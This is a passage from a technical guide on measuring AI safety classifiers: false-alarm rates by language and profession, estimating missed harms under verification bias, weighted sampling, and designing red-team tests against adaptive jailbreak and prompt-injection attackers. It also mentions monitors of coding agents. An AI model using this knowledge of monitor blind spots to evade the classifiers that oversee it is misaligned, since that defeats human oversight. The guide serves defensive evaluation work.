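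Reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's verdicts, so the company should mix flagged and unflagged cases. Reviewers should decide whether the content breaks the policy, not whether the user meant harm, which may be impossible to establish. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm or were doing legitimate research, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. User complaints are a poor substitute for review, since many people who are wrongly blocked will leave without complaining.

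### How well WildChat predicted production

Before release, a company can use public conversations to set the classifier's threshold and hope that the false-alarm rate will be similar on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues provide a rare check of whether it is, because they report both the rate they aimed for on WildChat and the rate in production.

| System | Refusal rate set on WildChat | Refusal rate in production |
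|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1%, for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

Refusal rates on WildChat were the right order of magnitude but too high in all three cases, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. Part of the gap for the cascade is expected, because its first stage removes some queries that the second would have flagged. The first two systems had the same rate on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other, so a tester could not have used WildChat to find out which would block fewer users.

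Some of the mismatch may be sampling error in the calibration. If a developer sets a rate of 0.1% using 10,000 conversations, only ten are above the threshold, and the true rate for similar conversations could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The rest would come from differences between WildChat users and Anthropic's customers. Another company could find that WildChat underestimates its refusals, so it should choose a starting threshold with the public data and then check it with shadow deployment.

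### Who gets the false alarms

A low average rate of false alarms can hide a group that receives most of them. For example, if a group sending 0.5% of the traffic had 10% of its queries wrongly blocked and nobody else had any blocked, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

Chemists are an obvious group to check when the policy is about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, and their classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They selected the conversations by topic without checking that they were harmless, so some of the blocks may have been correct. The classifiers also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. Exam questions aren't user traffic, but the difference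 suggests that a professional chemist would be blocked far more often than a student.

Biologists also encountered false positives. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce them, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

Language can divide users in the same way. The table shows invented results for a million harmless conversations on the company's app.

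| Language | Harmless conversations | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 190,000 | 1,900 | 1% |
| Polish | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 6,700 | 0.67% |

The company easily meets its 2% limit on false positives, even though the classifier wrongly blocks one Polish conversation in twelve. Its claim set a minimum recall for each language but only an overall limit on false positives. The claim also needs a false-positive limit for each language and for any profession the policy is likely to affect. Companies rarely know their users' professions, but they can group conversations by topic and review extra cases from the small groups.

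Heavy users encounter more false alarms than a per-query rate suggests. At 0.05% per query, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a month would have a 39% chance of being blocked at least once that month if errors were independent. A report should therefore also give the share of users who were wrongly blocked at least once and the share wrongly blocked repeatedly.

### When a result expires

A field result applies to one version of a classifier, under one policy, with the users of that period. New users can raise the false-alarm rate without any change to the classifier. If Polish conversations rose from 1% to 20% of the company's harmless traffic, while each language's false-alarm rate and the balance between English and Spanish stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 0.67% to about 2.1% and exceed the limit.

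A new underlying model can also change the false-alarm rate, even if users send the same requests. A model that writes longer and more technical answers gives an output classifier more to flag. A policy change alters which flags count as false alarms, so the company has to relabel its old sample before reusing it. For example, Anthropic's earlier false-alarm figures for biology no longer describe how often a biologist will encounter false alarms with Claude Fable 5.

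Users also respond to the classifier by rewording their requests, and some give up on the product. Suppose the group with a 10% block rate sends 0.5% of the traffic, and half of its members leave. The overall rate falls from 0.05% to 0.025%, which looks like an improvement even though the classifier hasn't changed. Shadow deployment can't detect this, since it blocks nobody.

Updates to the classifier can make test results out of date within weeks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, 15 kinds of threat got past it on customer traffic and each required an update, about one every six days. Automated retraining dealt with 14, and the company's security staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data. Each update may also change which harmless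 requests the classifier blocks, so a false-positive rate measured in April is weak evidence about the version running in June.

The company should decide in advance what will trigger a retest. These triggers would suit the chat app.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Launch in a new country, or a language's share of traffic doubles | Review of flagged cases from the new users |
| New underlying model or new classifier version | Replay, then shadow deployment |
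| Any change to the policy | Relabelling of the stored sample, then replay and shadow deployment |
| Any change to the threshold | Replay and review of the cases whose verdict changes |
| More blocked users reword their requests, or a group's traffic falls after release | Small release with a comparison group |
| The weekly flag rate leaves the range seen in shadow deployment, in either direction | Check that the classifier is running, then review new flags |
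| A month has passed | Review of a fresh sample |

The monthly review is necessary even if nothing else has happened, because a flag rate can stay level while attacks increase and false alarms fall. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes adding a layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct, and monitoring those estimates for changes. This provides an additional warning without new labels and is useful for deciding when to retest, but the estimates can themselves become unreliable when traffic changes, so people still have to review the flags.

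### Fixing the rules in advance

The people who decide whether a classifier is ready are often the ones who built it. If a month's results are disappointing, they can find reasons to exclude a bad day's data or count a doubtful flag as correct. Pre-registration prevents some of this by recording the rules for excluding data and judging flags before anyone looks at the results.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a pre-registered deployment of a detector for fabricated output in an AI agent system. Its developer had to decide when to let it act, as developers of misuse classifiers do. Wu, an independent researcher, set three conditions for switching it on after a shadow run: it had no unfixed false alarm of a kind that would recur, its running costs on days without flags were close to zero, and it had either caught a real fault or raised no flags at all.

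On its first production run, just before the registered period, the detector flagged repeated star ratings as filler text. About ten sources used such ratings, so the false alarm would have recurred daily. Wu fixed it the same day. The registered shadow run, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, produced no flags in 26 days, and Wu then switched the detector on.

Preparing for the switch also revealed two unnoticed faults. The program never loaded the file with the setting that was supposed to turn the detector on, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode. The program's automated tests had been writing made-up failures into the production records for about two months.

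The rules for analysing the next period excluded the first day after the switch because its records lacked a required field. They also did not allow Wu to claim 100% precision. The detector raised no flags in the 12 days that counted, so its precision was zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Wu states in the abstract that these rules were frozen before the period opened, but in the detailed account dates the freeze to 31 July, five days after the detector's first day in operation. The rules therefore protect against bias only if Wu had not yet looked at the results. The conditions for switching the detector on were also too easy to meet. A detector that crashed on the first day would have met them, because it would have raised no false alarms, produced no flags and cost nothing to run.

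A period without false alarms limits how common they can be, but only loosely when the period is short. If days are independent, 26 days without a false alarm put the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at about 11% of days. For 12 days the limit is 22%. A company can get a much tighter limit by counting reviewed harmless conversations instead of days, since no false alarms in 3,000 conversations would put the limit at about 0.1% of conversations.

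A lack of flags can also mean that the detector is missing faults. In offline tests, Wu's detector caught all six examples of faults it was built to find but none of four new kinds. On 18 August, while the detector was running, a person reading a routine report noticed two false credibility labels that it had missed. By 5 October, it had run for another 56 recorded days without raising a flag.

A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by sending a few known harmful test cases through the live system every day, marked so they aren't counted in the traffic figures. If the classifier stops flagging them, something has broken. The company should write this check into its rules before shadow deployment begins, along with the dates, the classifier version, the threshold, the limits for each group and how it will treat undecided cases. It should also commit to publishing the result if the classifier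 flags nothing.

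## Estimating missed harms when harmful inputs are rare

Estimating a classifier's recall on live traffic requires checking the cases it passed for harm, and very few of those cases are harmful.

Suppose the hypothetical company's app handles a million exchanges in a month, each a request and its answer, and 100 of them break the policy. The classifier has 80% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate.

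| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 500 | 580 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 999,400 | 999,420 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 80/580, or about 14%, which the company can measure by reading the 580 flagged exchanges. The 20 misses are among the 999,420 unflagged exchanges, about one in 50,000. The company doesn't know there are 20, and it can't calculate recall without that number.

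### Verification bias

If reviewers read only the flagged exchanges, every harmful exchange they find is one the classifier caught, so its recall appears to be 100%. If users also report two of the misses, recall appears to be 80/82, or 98%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets a more reliable check of whether the test was right.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. Among patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. The standard correction scales each group up to its full size:

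estimated cases in a group = size of the group × share of its checked members who have the disease.

This gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 cases with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 with normal ones, so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If there had been two missed cases instead of five among the 40 biopsies, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because no missed cases had turned up. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

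The company's estimate would be worse. Suppose the company reads all 580 flags and a random 3,000 of the other exchanges. There is a 94% chance that the sample contains none of the 20 misses, which would make the corrected recall 100%. If the sample contains one, the company estimates 333 misses and a recall of 19%. More misses in the sample would lower the estimate further, so no possible result is close to the true recall of 80%.

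Using different reviewers for flagged and unflagged inputs adds another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that accuracy looks too high when patients with positive results get a better check than those with negative ones. A company would make the same mistake if experts reviewed the flagged inputs and a quick automated check covered the rest.

A company can find nearly all the hate speech it removes before anyone reports it, yet leave most hate speech on its platform. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that Facebook had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, acknowledges that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes an internal study from the same year, which estimated that Facebook might act on as little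 as 3% to 5% of hate. For example, if there were 10,000 hateful posts, and Facebook removed 400 and found 388 of those before anyone reported them, it would have found 97% of the posts it removed but removed only 4% of the total.

The internal estimate isn't the classifier's recall either, because, according to Rosen, Facebook removes a post automatically only when it is very confident, and may show doubtful posts to fewer people. He prefers to measure prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech, which was about 0.05%. Prevalence measures what users encounter, but it can fall either because the classifier improves or because people post less hate. If a classifier misses 20 harmful exchanges per million, its recall is 80% if it catches 80 others, but 29% if it catches only 8.

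Public datasets have the same bias if a classifier helped choose which items people labelled. For its first 7,599 items, *ToxicChat* (2023) used a toxicity classifier to filter out 4,668 with low scores, and people labelled the other 2,931. In a small trial, this filter removed 1 of 48 toxic items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of almost 0% to 11% for the share lost.

### How little a clean review proves

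If reviewers read *n* random exchanges and find nothing harmful, the rate of harm could still be above zero. The highest rate, *p*, that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean reviews, up to 0.1% of the unflagged exchanges, or about 1,000, could still be harmful, so the company has only shown that recall is above 80/1,080, or about 7%. To show a recall of 80%, it would have to rule out more than 20 misses, which takes about 150,000 clean reviews, or 1,250 hours of reading at 30 seconds each.

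The last column of the table gives the chance that the company would get a clean sample if its recall really were 80%.

| Unflagged exchanges reviewed, none harmful | Recall is at least | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7% | 94% |
| 15,000 | 29% | 74% |
| 37,500 | 50% | 47% |
| 150,000 | 80% | 4% |

A classifier with a recall of 80% would almost certainly fail a test designed to show a recall of 80%. Even one with a recall of 95%, or about four misses, would pass only about half the time. A company should set its pass mark well below the recall it expects, or budget for a sample large enough to contain some misses.

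These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful exchange they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers recognise only two-thirds of harmful exchanges, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to 4.5/*n*.

Estimating the rate takes more reviews than setting a limit on it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labels needed to estimate a failure rate with a given relative precision is inversely proportional to that rate. In its experiments, 2,000 outputs from each model typically contained no failures, and comparing two models by random sampling would have taken a few hundred thousand outputs in total. The hypothetical company's test described earlier assumed a sample with 400 harmful conversations.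 If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the company would have to read about four million random conversations to find that many.

Some researchers have reviewed a large sample of unflagged cases. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), one language model labelled conversations between programmers, and a second picked out doubtful labels for people to check. An annotator reviewed 4,800 conversations that the first model had labelled non-toxic, drawn from the 122,883 that the second had not picked out. Four (0.083%) were toxic, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023% to 0.213%.

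The study calls this a false-negative rate and concludes that the system misses very few toxic conversations. But 0.083% is the share of conversations labelled non-toxic that are toxic, and the share of toxic conversations that the model missed is much higher. The study's overall error rate of 0.105% implies that the model labelled only about 780 of the 122,883 toxic, and about 750 of those correctly. Scaling up the four errors gives about 100 missed conversations. Recall in this part of the data was therefore about 88%, and it could be anywhere from 74% to 96%. (The study does not do this calculation.)

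### Sampling where harm is more likely

Reviewers find more misses if they read more of the exchanges that look suspicious. The company can run a second classifier on the unflagged exchanges and choose those with high scores more often. It then has to correct for this choice, or it would greatly overestimate the number of misses. If exchange *i* has a known probability π*ᵢ* of being in the sample, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

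estimated misses = sum of 1/π*ᵢ* over the harmful exchanges that reviewers find.

A harmful exchange that had a one in nine chance of selection counts as nine. The estimate is unbiased even if the second classifier's scores are poor, as long as every exchange has some chance of selection.

The table applies this to the example, with 3,000 reviews divided equally between three score bands. The company doesn't know the figures in the third column. The last column shows each band's contribution to the variance of the estimate, which is approximately the sum of (1/π*ᵢ* − 1) over all the misses in the band.

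| Second classifier's score | Unflagged exchanges | Misses | Reviewed | Weight (1/π) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 9 | 32 |
| Low | 989,420 | 4 | 1,000 | 989 | 3,954 |

Reviewers find all 12 misses in the high band. In the middle band, they will most likely find either none or one. Finding none gives an estimate of 12 total misses and 87% recall, while finding one gives 21 misses and 79% recall. Both recall estimates are far closer to the true value than the 100% or 19% from a uniform sample of the same size.

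But the low band accounts for 99% of the variance, although it contains only a fifth of the misses. About one time in 250, reviewers will find one of its four misses, and the estimate will jump by 989. Otherwise they will find none, and by the rule of three, the band could still contain up to 2,970. The company can then guarantee a recall of only about 3%, less than the 7% it could guarantee with 3,000 uniform reviews, because it used two-thirds of its reviews on other bands.

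The method's main weakness is that the low band contains the harms neither classifier recognises, such as a new kind of attack or a request in slang that neither has learned. The company can rule out a large number of these harms only by reading many low-score exchanges. To show a recall of at least 50%, it would have to read all 10,000 exchanges in the top two bands and about 46,000 in the low band, and find no harm in the low band. A second classifier trained on different data helps more than one that makes the same mistakes as the first, because it moves some of the harms the first one misses into the higher bands.

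Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set an item's chance of selection in proportion to

views × (score^γ + ε),

where γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives even an item with a score near zero some chance. In three policy areas, using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone.

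Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the policy, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising γ to 2 narrowed it slightly more. But at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because violations with modest scores had a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight when selected. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased but the interval widened by up to 63%.

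That simulation was an easier case than the company's. Violations were 50 times as common, and their scores followed a distribution in which only about three in a million would fall below 0.1. The simulation therefore contained almost none of the harms that cause most of the difficulty in the low band.

The company can also combine score bands with weighting inside each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this at Amazon on six datasets. For a model that reads handwritten digits and makes errors 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, weighting by a poor score did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands made it better than random. Weighting alone did better than the combination on another set of digits.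 The lowest error rate in these experiments was 0.44%, more than 200 times the rate of misses among the company's unflagged exchanges, so the company shouldn't count on an equally large reduction in labels.

### Combining model labels with human ones

A language model can label all the unflagged exchanges, which people can't, but treating its labels as correct is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tried this on several real problems, and every resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

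The problem is severe when harm is rare, since even an accurate judge will produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a judge catches 14 of the 20 misses and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. It then marks 1,014 exchanges, and counting them all as misses would give a recall of 80/1,094, or 7%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates of rare mental health emergencies.

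Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge with a small random sample of human labels. If a harmful exchange counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the estimate in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

miss rate = λ × (average judge label on exchanges people didn't read) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) on those they did.

The first part uses the judge's labels on nearly all the traffic, and the second part subtracts the judge's average error. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased.

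An unbiased estimate can still be too erratic to be useful. Suppose people label 3,000 random exchanges and λ is 1. On average, the sample will contain about three of the judge's false alarms. If it contains exactly three, the estimate is 1,014 − 999, or about 15 misses, which is close to the truth. If it contains two, the estimate is about 350 misses, and if it contains four, the estimate is about minus 320. These estimates vary much more than estimates from the human labels alone. Inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than human labels alone, and *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing λ from the data.

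In the example, the best λ is about 0.014, which gives the judge almost no weight and reduces the variance by only 1%. With a far better judge that made only ten false alarms in the whole million, the best λ would be 0.58 and the variance would fall by 41%. But the company couldn't find that value from its own sample. A sample with no harmful exchanges gives no information about how well the judge detects them, so the procedure would set λ to 0.

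Having people read everything this judge marks would be better. That takes 24 reviews and finds 14 of the 20 misses, and it amounts to weighted sampling with the judge as the second classifier. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for common problems. If 2% of the unflagged exchanges contained mild insults, and the judge caught 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, prediction-powered inference would help about as much as doubling the number of human labels.

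*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that instead limits the judge's recall and false-positive rate to plausible ranges and finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels. This reduced the variance most when there were few human labels, but it introduced a small bias. A small bias matters more when harm is this rare. If the company's assumption about the judge's false-positive rate were wrong by 0.01 percentage points, its estimate of missed harms would be off by more than 100.

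### Planted cases, reports and incidents

The company can also test the classifier on exchanges it already knows are harmful. It can plant them in the live system, collect them from users or take them from past incidents. This measures recall directly with few reviews, but only for the kinds of harm each source contains.

Planted cases are the easiest to control. If the classifier catches 45 of 50, its recall on them is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. But planted cases over-represent harms that the staff can think of and wording clear enough for everyone to agree on the label. The staff can make them more realistic by placing them inside long conversations and copying the typing errors and mixed languages of real users. The results are most useful for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same cases.

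User reports over-represent harms that bother the person who sees them. Someone who receives an insult may complain, but someone who asked for help breaking into an account and got it has no reason to. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of violations at Pinterest. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

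Staff reports offer a similar check on what a monitor misses. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run a monitor on tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. The monitor's recall on such cases could be as low as 74% if there were ten reports, or 97% if there were 100. Neither figure would apply to misbehaviour that employees didn't notice. The monitor also raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, but many came from deliberate red-teaming, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

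Recorded incidents over-represent harms serious enough for someone to investigate and trace back to the app. They also tend to be old, and the developer has usually fixed the classifier after each one, often by training on it. High recall on past incidents may therefore only show that the fixes worked. Testing the version that was running at the time avoids this problem, but it measures a classifier that is no longer in use.

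The company should report recall separately for each source, because an average across sources would depend on how many cases it collected from each. It can also use known misses to find others, for example by searching for unflagged exchanges with similar wording. Horvitz–Thompson weights don't apply to misses found this way, because nobody knows each one's chance of being found.

Such misses can still disprove a claim about recall. The company promised a recall of at least 85%, and its classifier caught 80 harmful exchanges this month. If the company confirms 15 misses, from any combination of sources, recall for the month is at most 80/95, or about 84%, and any further misses would lower it. Planted cases could not prove that the company met its target, however many it used.

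### Traffic that nobody may read

All these methods require someone to read some real exchanges, but many business customers have contracts that forbid it. Some contracts also stop the developer from storing the traffic or having another model examine it.

If the developer is allowed to process the traffic with models, it can have one summarise it. Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, described in *Clio* (2024), groups conversations by topic and collects summaries instead of full conversations. This can reveal a large new category of misuse, but it is unlikely to help count 20 unrelated misses in a million exchanges, because those misses may not form a group and a summary may leave out the detail that made an answer harmful.

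A developer can also train a model to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *CorrectGuard*, using 13 public datasets and three classifiers (Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B). They gave the predictor the input and the classifier's verdict, and tested it on each dataset after training it on the others, because a developer would have no labels for private traffic.

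The predictions were often useful. The classifiers' verdicts were right 58% to 69% of the time on average. Given instructions and ten labelled examples, GPT-5.4 judged whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were right with up to 84% accuracy. The gains were smaller for the two better classifiers. With Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 was more accurate than simply trusting the verdict in only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on how Faulkner and colleagues chose its instructions and examples.

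Smaller models also estimated the probability that each verdict was correct, and these estimates were good for ranking the verdicts. With the best models, one could accept the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the classifier, with at most one in ten wrong. Without ranking, about a third or more were wrong.

The predicted probabilities were unreliable. Faulkner and colleagues grouped verdicts by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The average gap was about 21 percentage points for the best combination of predictor and classifier. They conclude that their method is suited to ranking verdicts and deciding which not to trust, but not necessarily to estimating a classifier's overall accuracy.

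In the company's example, only 520 of a million verdicts are wrong (500 false alarms and 20 misses). An accuracy estimate that was off by 21 percentage points would be off by 210,000 verdicts. The predictor could still help the company decide which exchanges to send to a slower, more accurate model, if the company's contracts allow that.

Some contracts don't allow any model to read the text. For these cases, Faulkner and colleagues converted each input to a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, with random changes to make the original hard to recover. A predictor using these strings could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two classifiers' verdicts if at most one in ten accepted verdicts could be wrong. The privacy protection removed most of the information the predictor needed.

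A customer can usually read its own traffic even if the developer can't. The developer could give the customer the second classifier and the sampling program, train the customer's reviewers on the policy, and ask only for the number of exchanges, reviews and misses in each score band. These counts are enough to calculate the weighted estimate and its uncertainty. If the customer refuses, the developer can measure recall on planted cases and on traffic from users who have agreed to a review, and should limit its claim to those cases and that traffic.

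## Testing against attackers who adapt

Datasets and traffic samples test a classifier only on inputs that already exist. An adaptive attacker sees what the classifier blocks and then chooses the next input, so a classifier that scores well on existing inputs can still fail often against that attacker. To measure how often, a developer has to pay people or run programs to search for failures, and record how much effort the search took.

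### Why a fixed dataset sets no limit

Recall is an average. If *c*(*x*) is 1 when the classifier flags a harmful input *x* and 0 when it misses it, then

recall = average of *c*(*x*) over the harmful items in the dataset,

attacker's result = lowest *c*(*x*) among all the harmful inputs the attacker can find.

A classifier's average accuracy on a test dataset can be 99.9% even if its accuracy on one of the inputs is 0. A more diverse dataset makes the average more representative of ordinary use, but an attacker needs only one input that the classifier misses, and that input may not be in the dataset.

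Two classifiers with the same recall can also differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Suppose each misses 100 of 10,000 harmful items, a recall of 99%. The first classifier's misses have nothing in common, but the second's all share a feature. An attacker who identifies that feature can get almost any request past the second classifier.

Even a large random test can miss phrasings that an adaptive attacker could find. Suppose an attacker can put a request in 100 million ways, and a tester tries 100,000 of them at random without finding a miss. By the rule of three, up to 3,000 of the 100 million could still work. A random tester will rarely come across one, but an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt may find one much sooner.

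Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that success against fixed attacks gives a false sense of security. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested the same agent defences against both kinds of attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done best against fixed ones.

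Some defences withstand adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated adaptive attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter on the model's answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter can resist this attacker, but weaker evidence about safety classifiers, because checking an answer for a secret chosen in advance is easier than judging whether unfamiliar content is harmful.

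Replaying old attacks is still useful for comparing designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by testers whose work had never been in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. But those testers weren't responding to the probe's verdicts, so this figure doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts to those verdicts would succeed.

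### Designing a red-team test

A red-team test needs a goal and a rule for success before it starts. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

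Grading the content matters because an attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two successful attacks to questions from a hard science test. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. A rule that counted every unblocked answer as a success would treat the two attacks as equally dangerous. The developer should also record the classifier's verdict separately from the final result.

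The rule should also set how reliably an attack has to work. OpenAI's public bounty programme for safety problems requires a hijacked agent's behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The programme leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns and rejects widely known problems. These rules suit a company looking for new faults to fix, but they mean the number of accepted reports can't be used as a failure rate.

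The hypothetical company has already promised to hire twenty outside testers for 40 hours each. The table fills in the rest of the design.

| Element | The company's rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ten set tasks that break its policy on account and computer break-ins, plus three practice tasks with marking guides | Testers spend their time on content the policy allows |
| Success | Usable answers to more than two of the ten tasks, each reproducible in at least half of repeated tries | One lucky answer decides the result |
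| Skill | Ten experienced red-teamers and ten security engineers | Testers get an answer but can't tell whether it would work |
| Access | The same app as customers, with a description of the classifier; testers see blocks but not scores | The result depends on keeping the design secret |
| Pay | An hourly fee, plus a bonus for each task solved | The best testers leave after a few hours |
| Queries | 5,000 per tester, with no account suspensions | Nobody knows how many attempts a failure took |

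*The Attacker Moves Second* recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. This is more realistic than it may seem, because attackers can learn a lot from seeing which attempts are blocked, and staff may leave or leak documents. The paper also found that people still do better than programs in some settings. On a selected set of defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded every time. A company that tests only with automated attacks should claim robustness only against those attacks.

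The AI Security Institute recommends having third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It distinguishes safeguards that stop harmful behaviour from those that keep attackers off the system, such as account bans. If testers' accounts are exempt from bans, the test measures only the first kind. Those testers should still attack the deployed system rather than a separate copy of the classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound.

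Pay affects who takes part. Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 for an attack that worked on every question, with a 5% increase for each additional especially detailed answer. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing their newest system and found one serious failure. A full $35,000 award for that failure would have averaged about $20 per hour of everyone's work, though smaller successes also earned money. Specialists may have better uses for their time, so the hypothetical company also pays by the hour. Public contests can offer more in total. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models.

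A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, which can change the result as much as the testers' skill. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's tests, which hid instructions in content the model processed, compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 150 attacks would succeed about 21% of the time. The real rate could be higher if attackers learn, or lower if some cases are impossible to break.

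### Measuring effort

A determined search will usually find a failure eventually, so testers often measure how much effort it took to find the first one or how often failures occurred, though each measure has a weakness.

Reporting failures per thousand queries lets a developer compare tests of different sizes. But a tester can use a script to send thousands of nearly identical queries, which lowers the rate without making the classifier safer. The rate also gives every failure the same weight. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for cyber misuse from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The scale grades each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of misuse it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The group advises against relying on the draft yet, but a test report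 could already describe each failure in those terms.

Hours to first failure is easier to understand. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, about six months apart. The testers still defeated every system. Their skill and tools will have changed over those months, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the safeguards, which may have been larger.

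Cost to first failure combines the costs of labour, computing and queries. It suits a claim about attackers with a limited budget, but the developer has to say which attacker's costs it covers, because an attacker who already owns the tools will pay less than one who has to build them.

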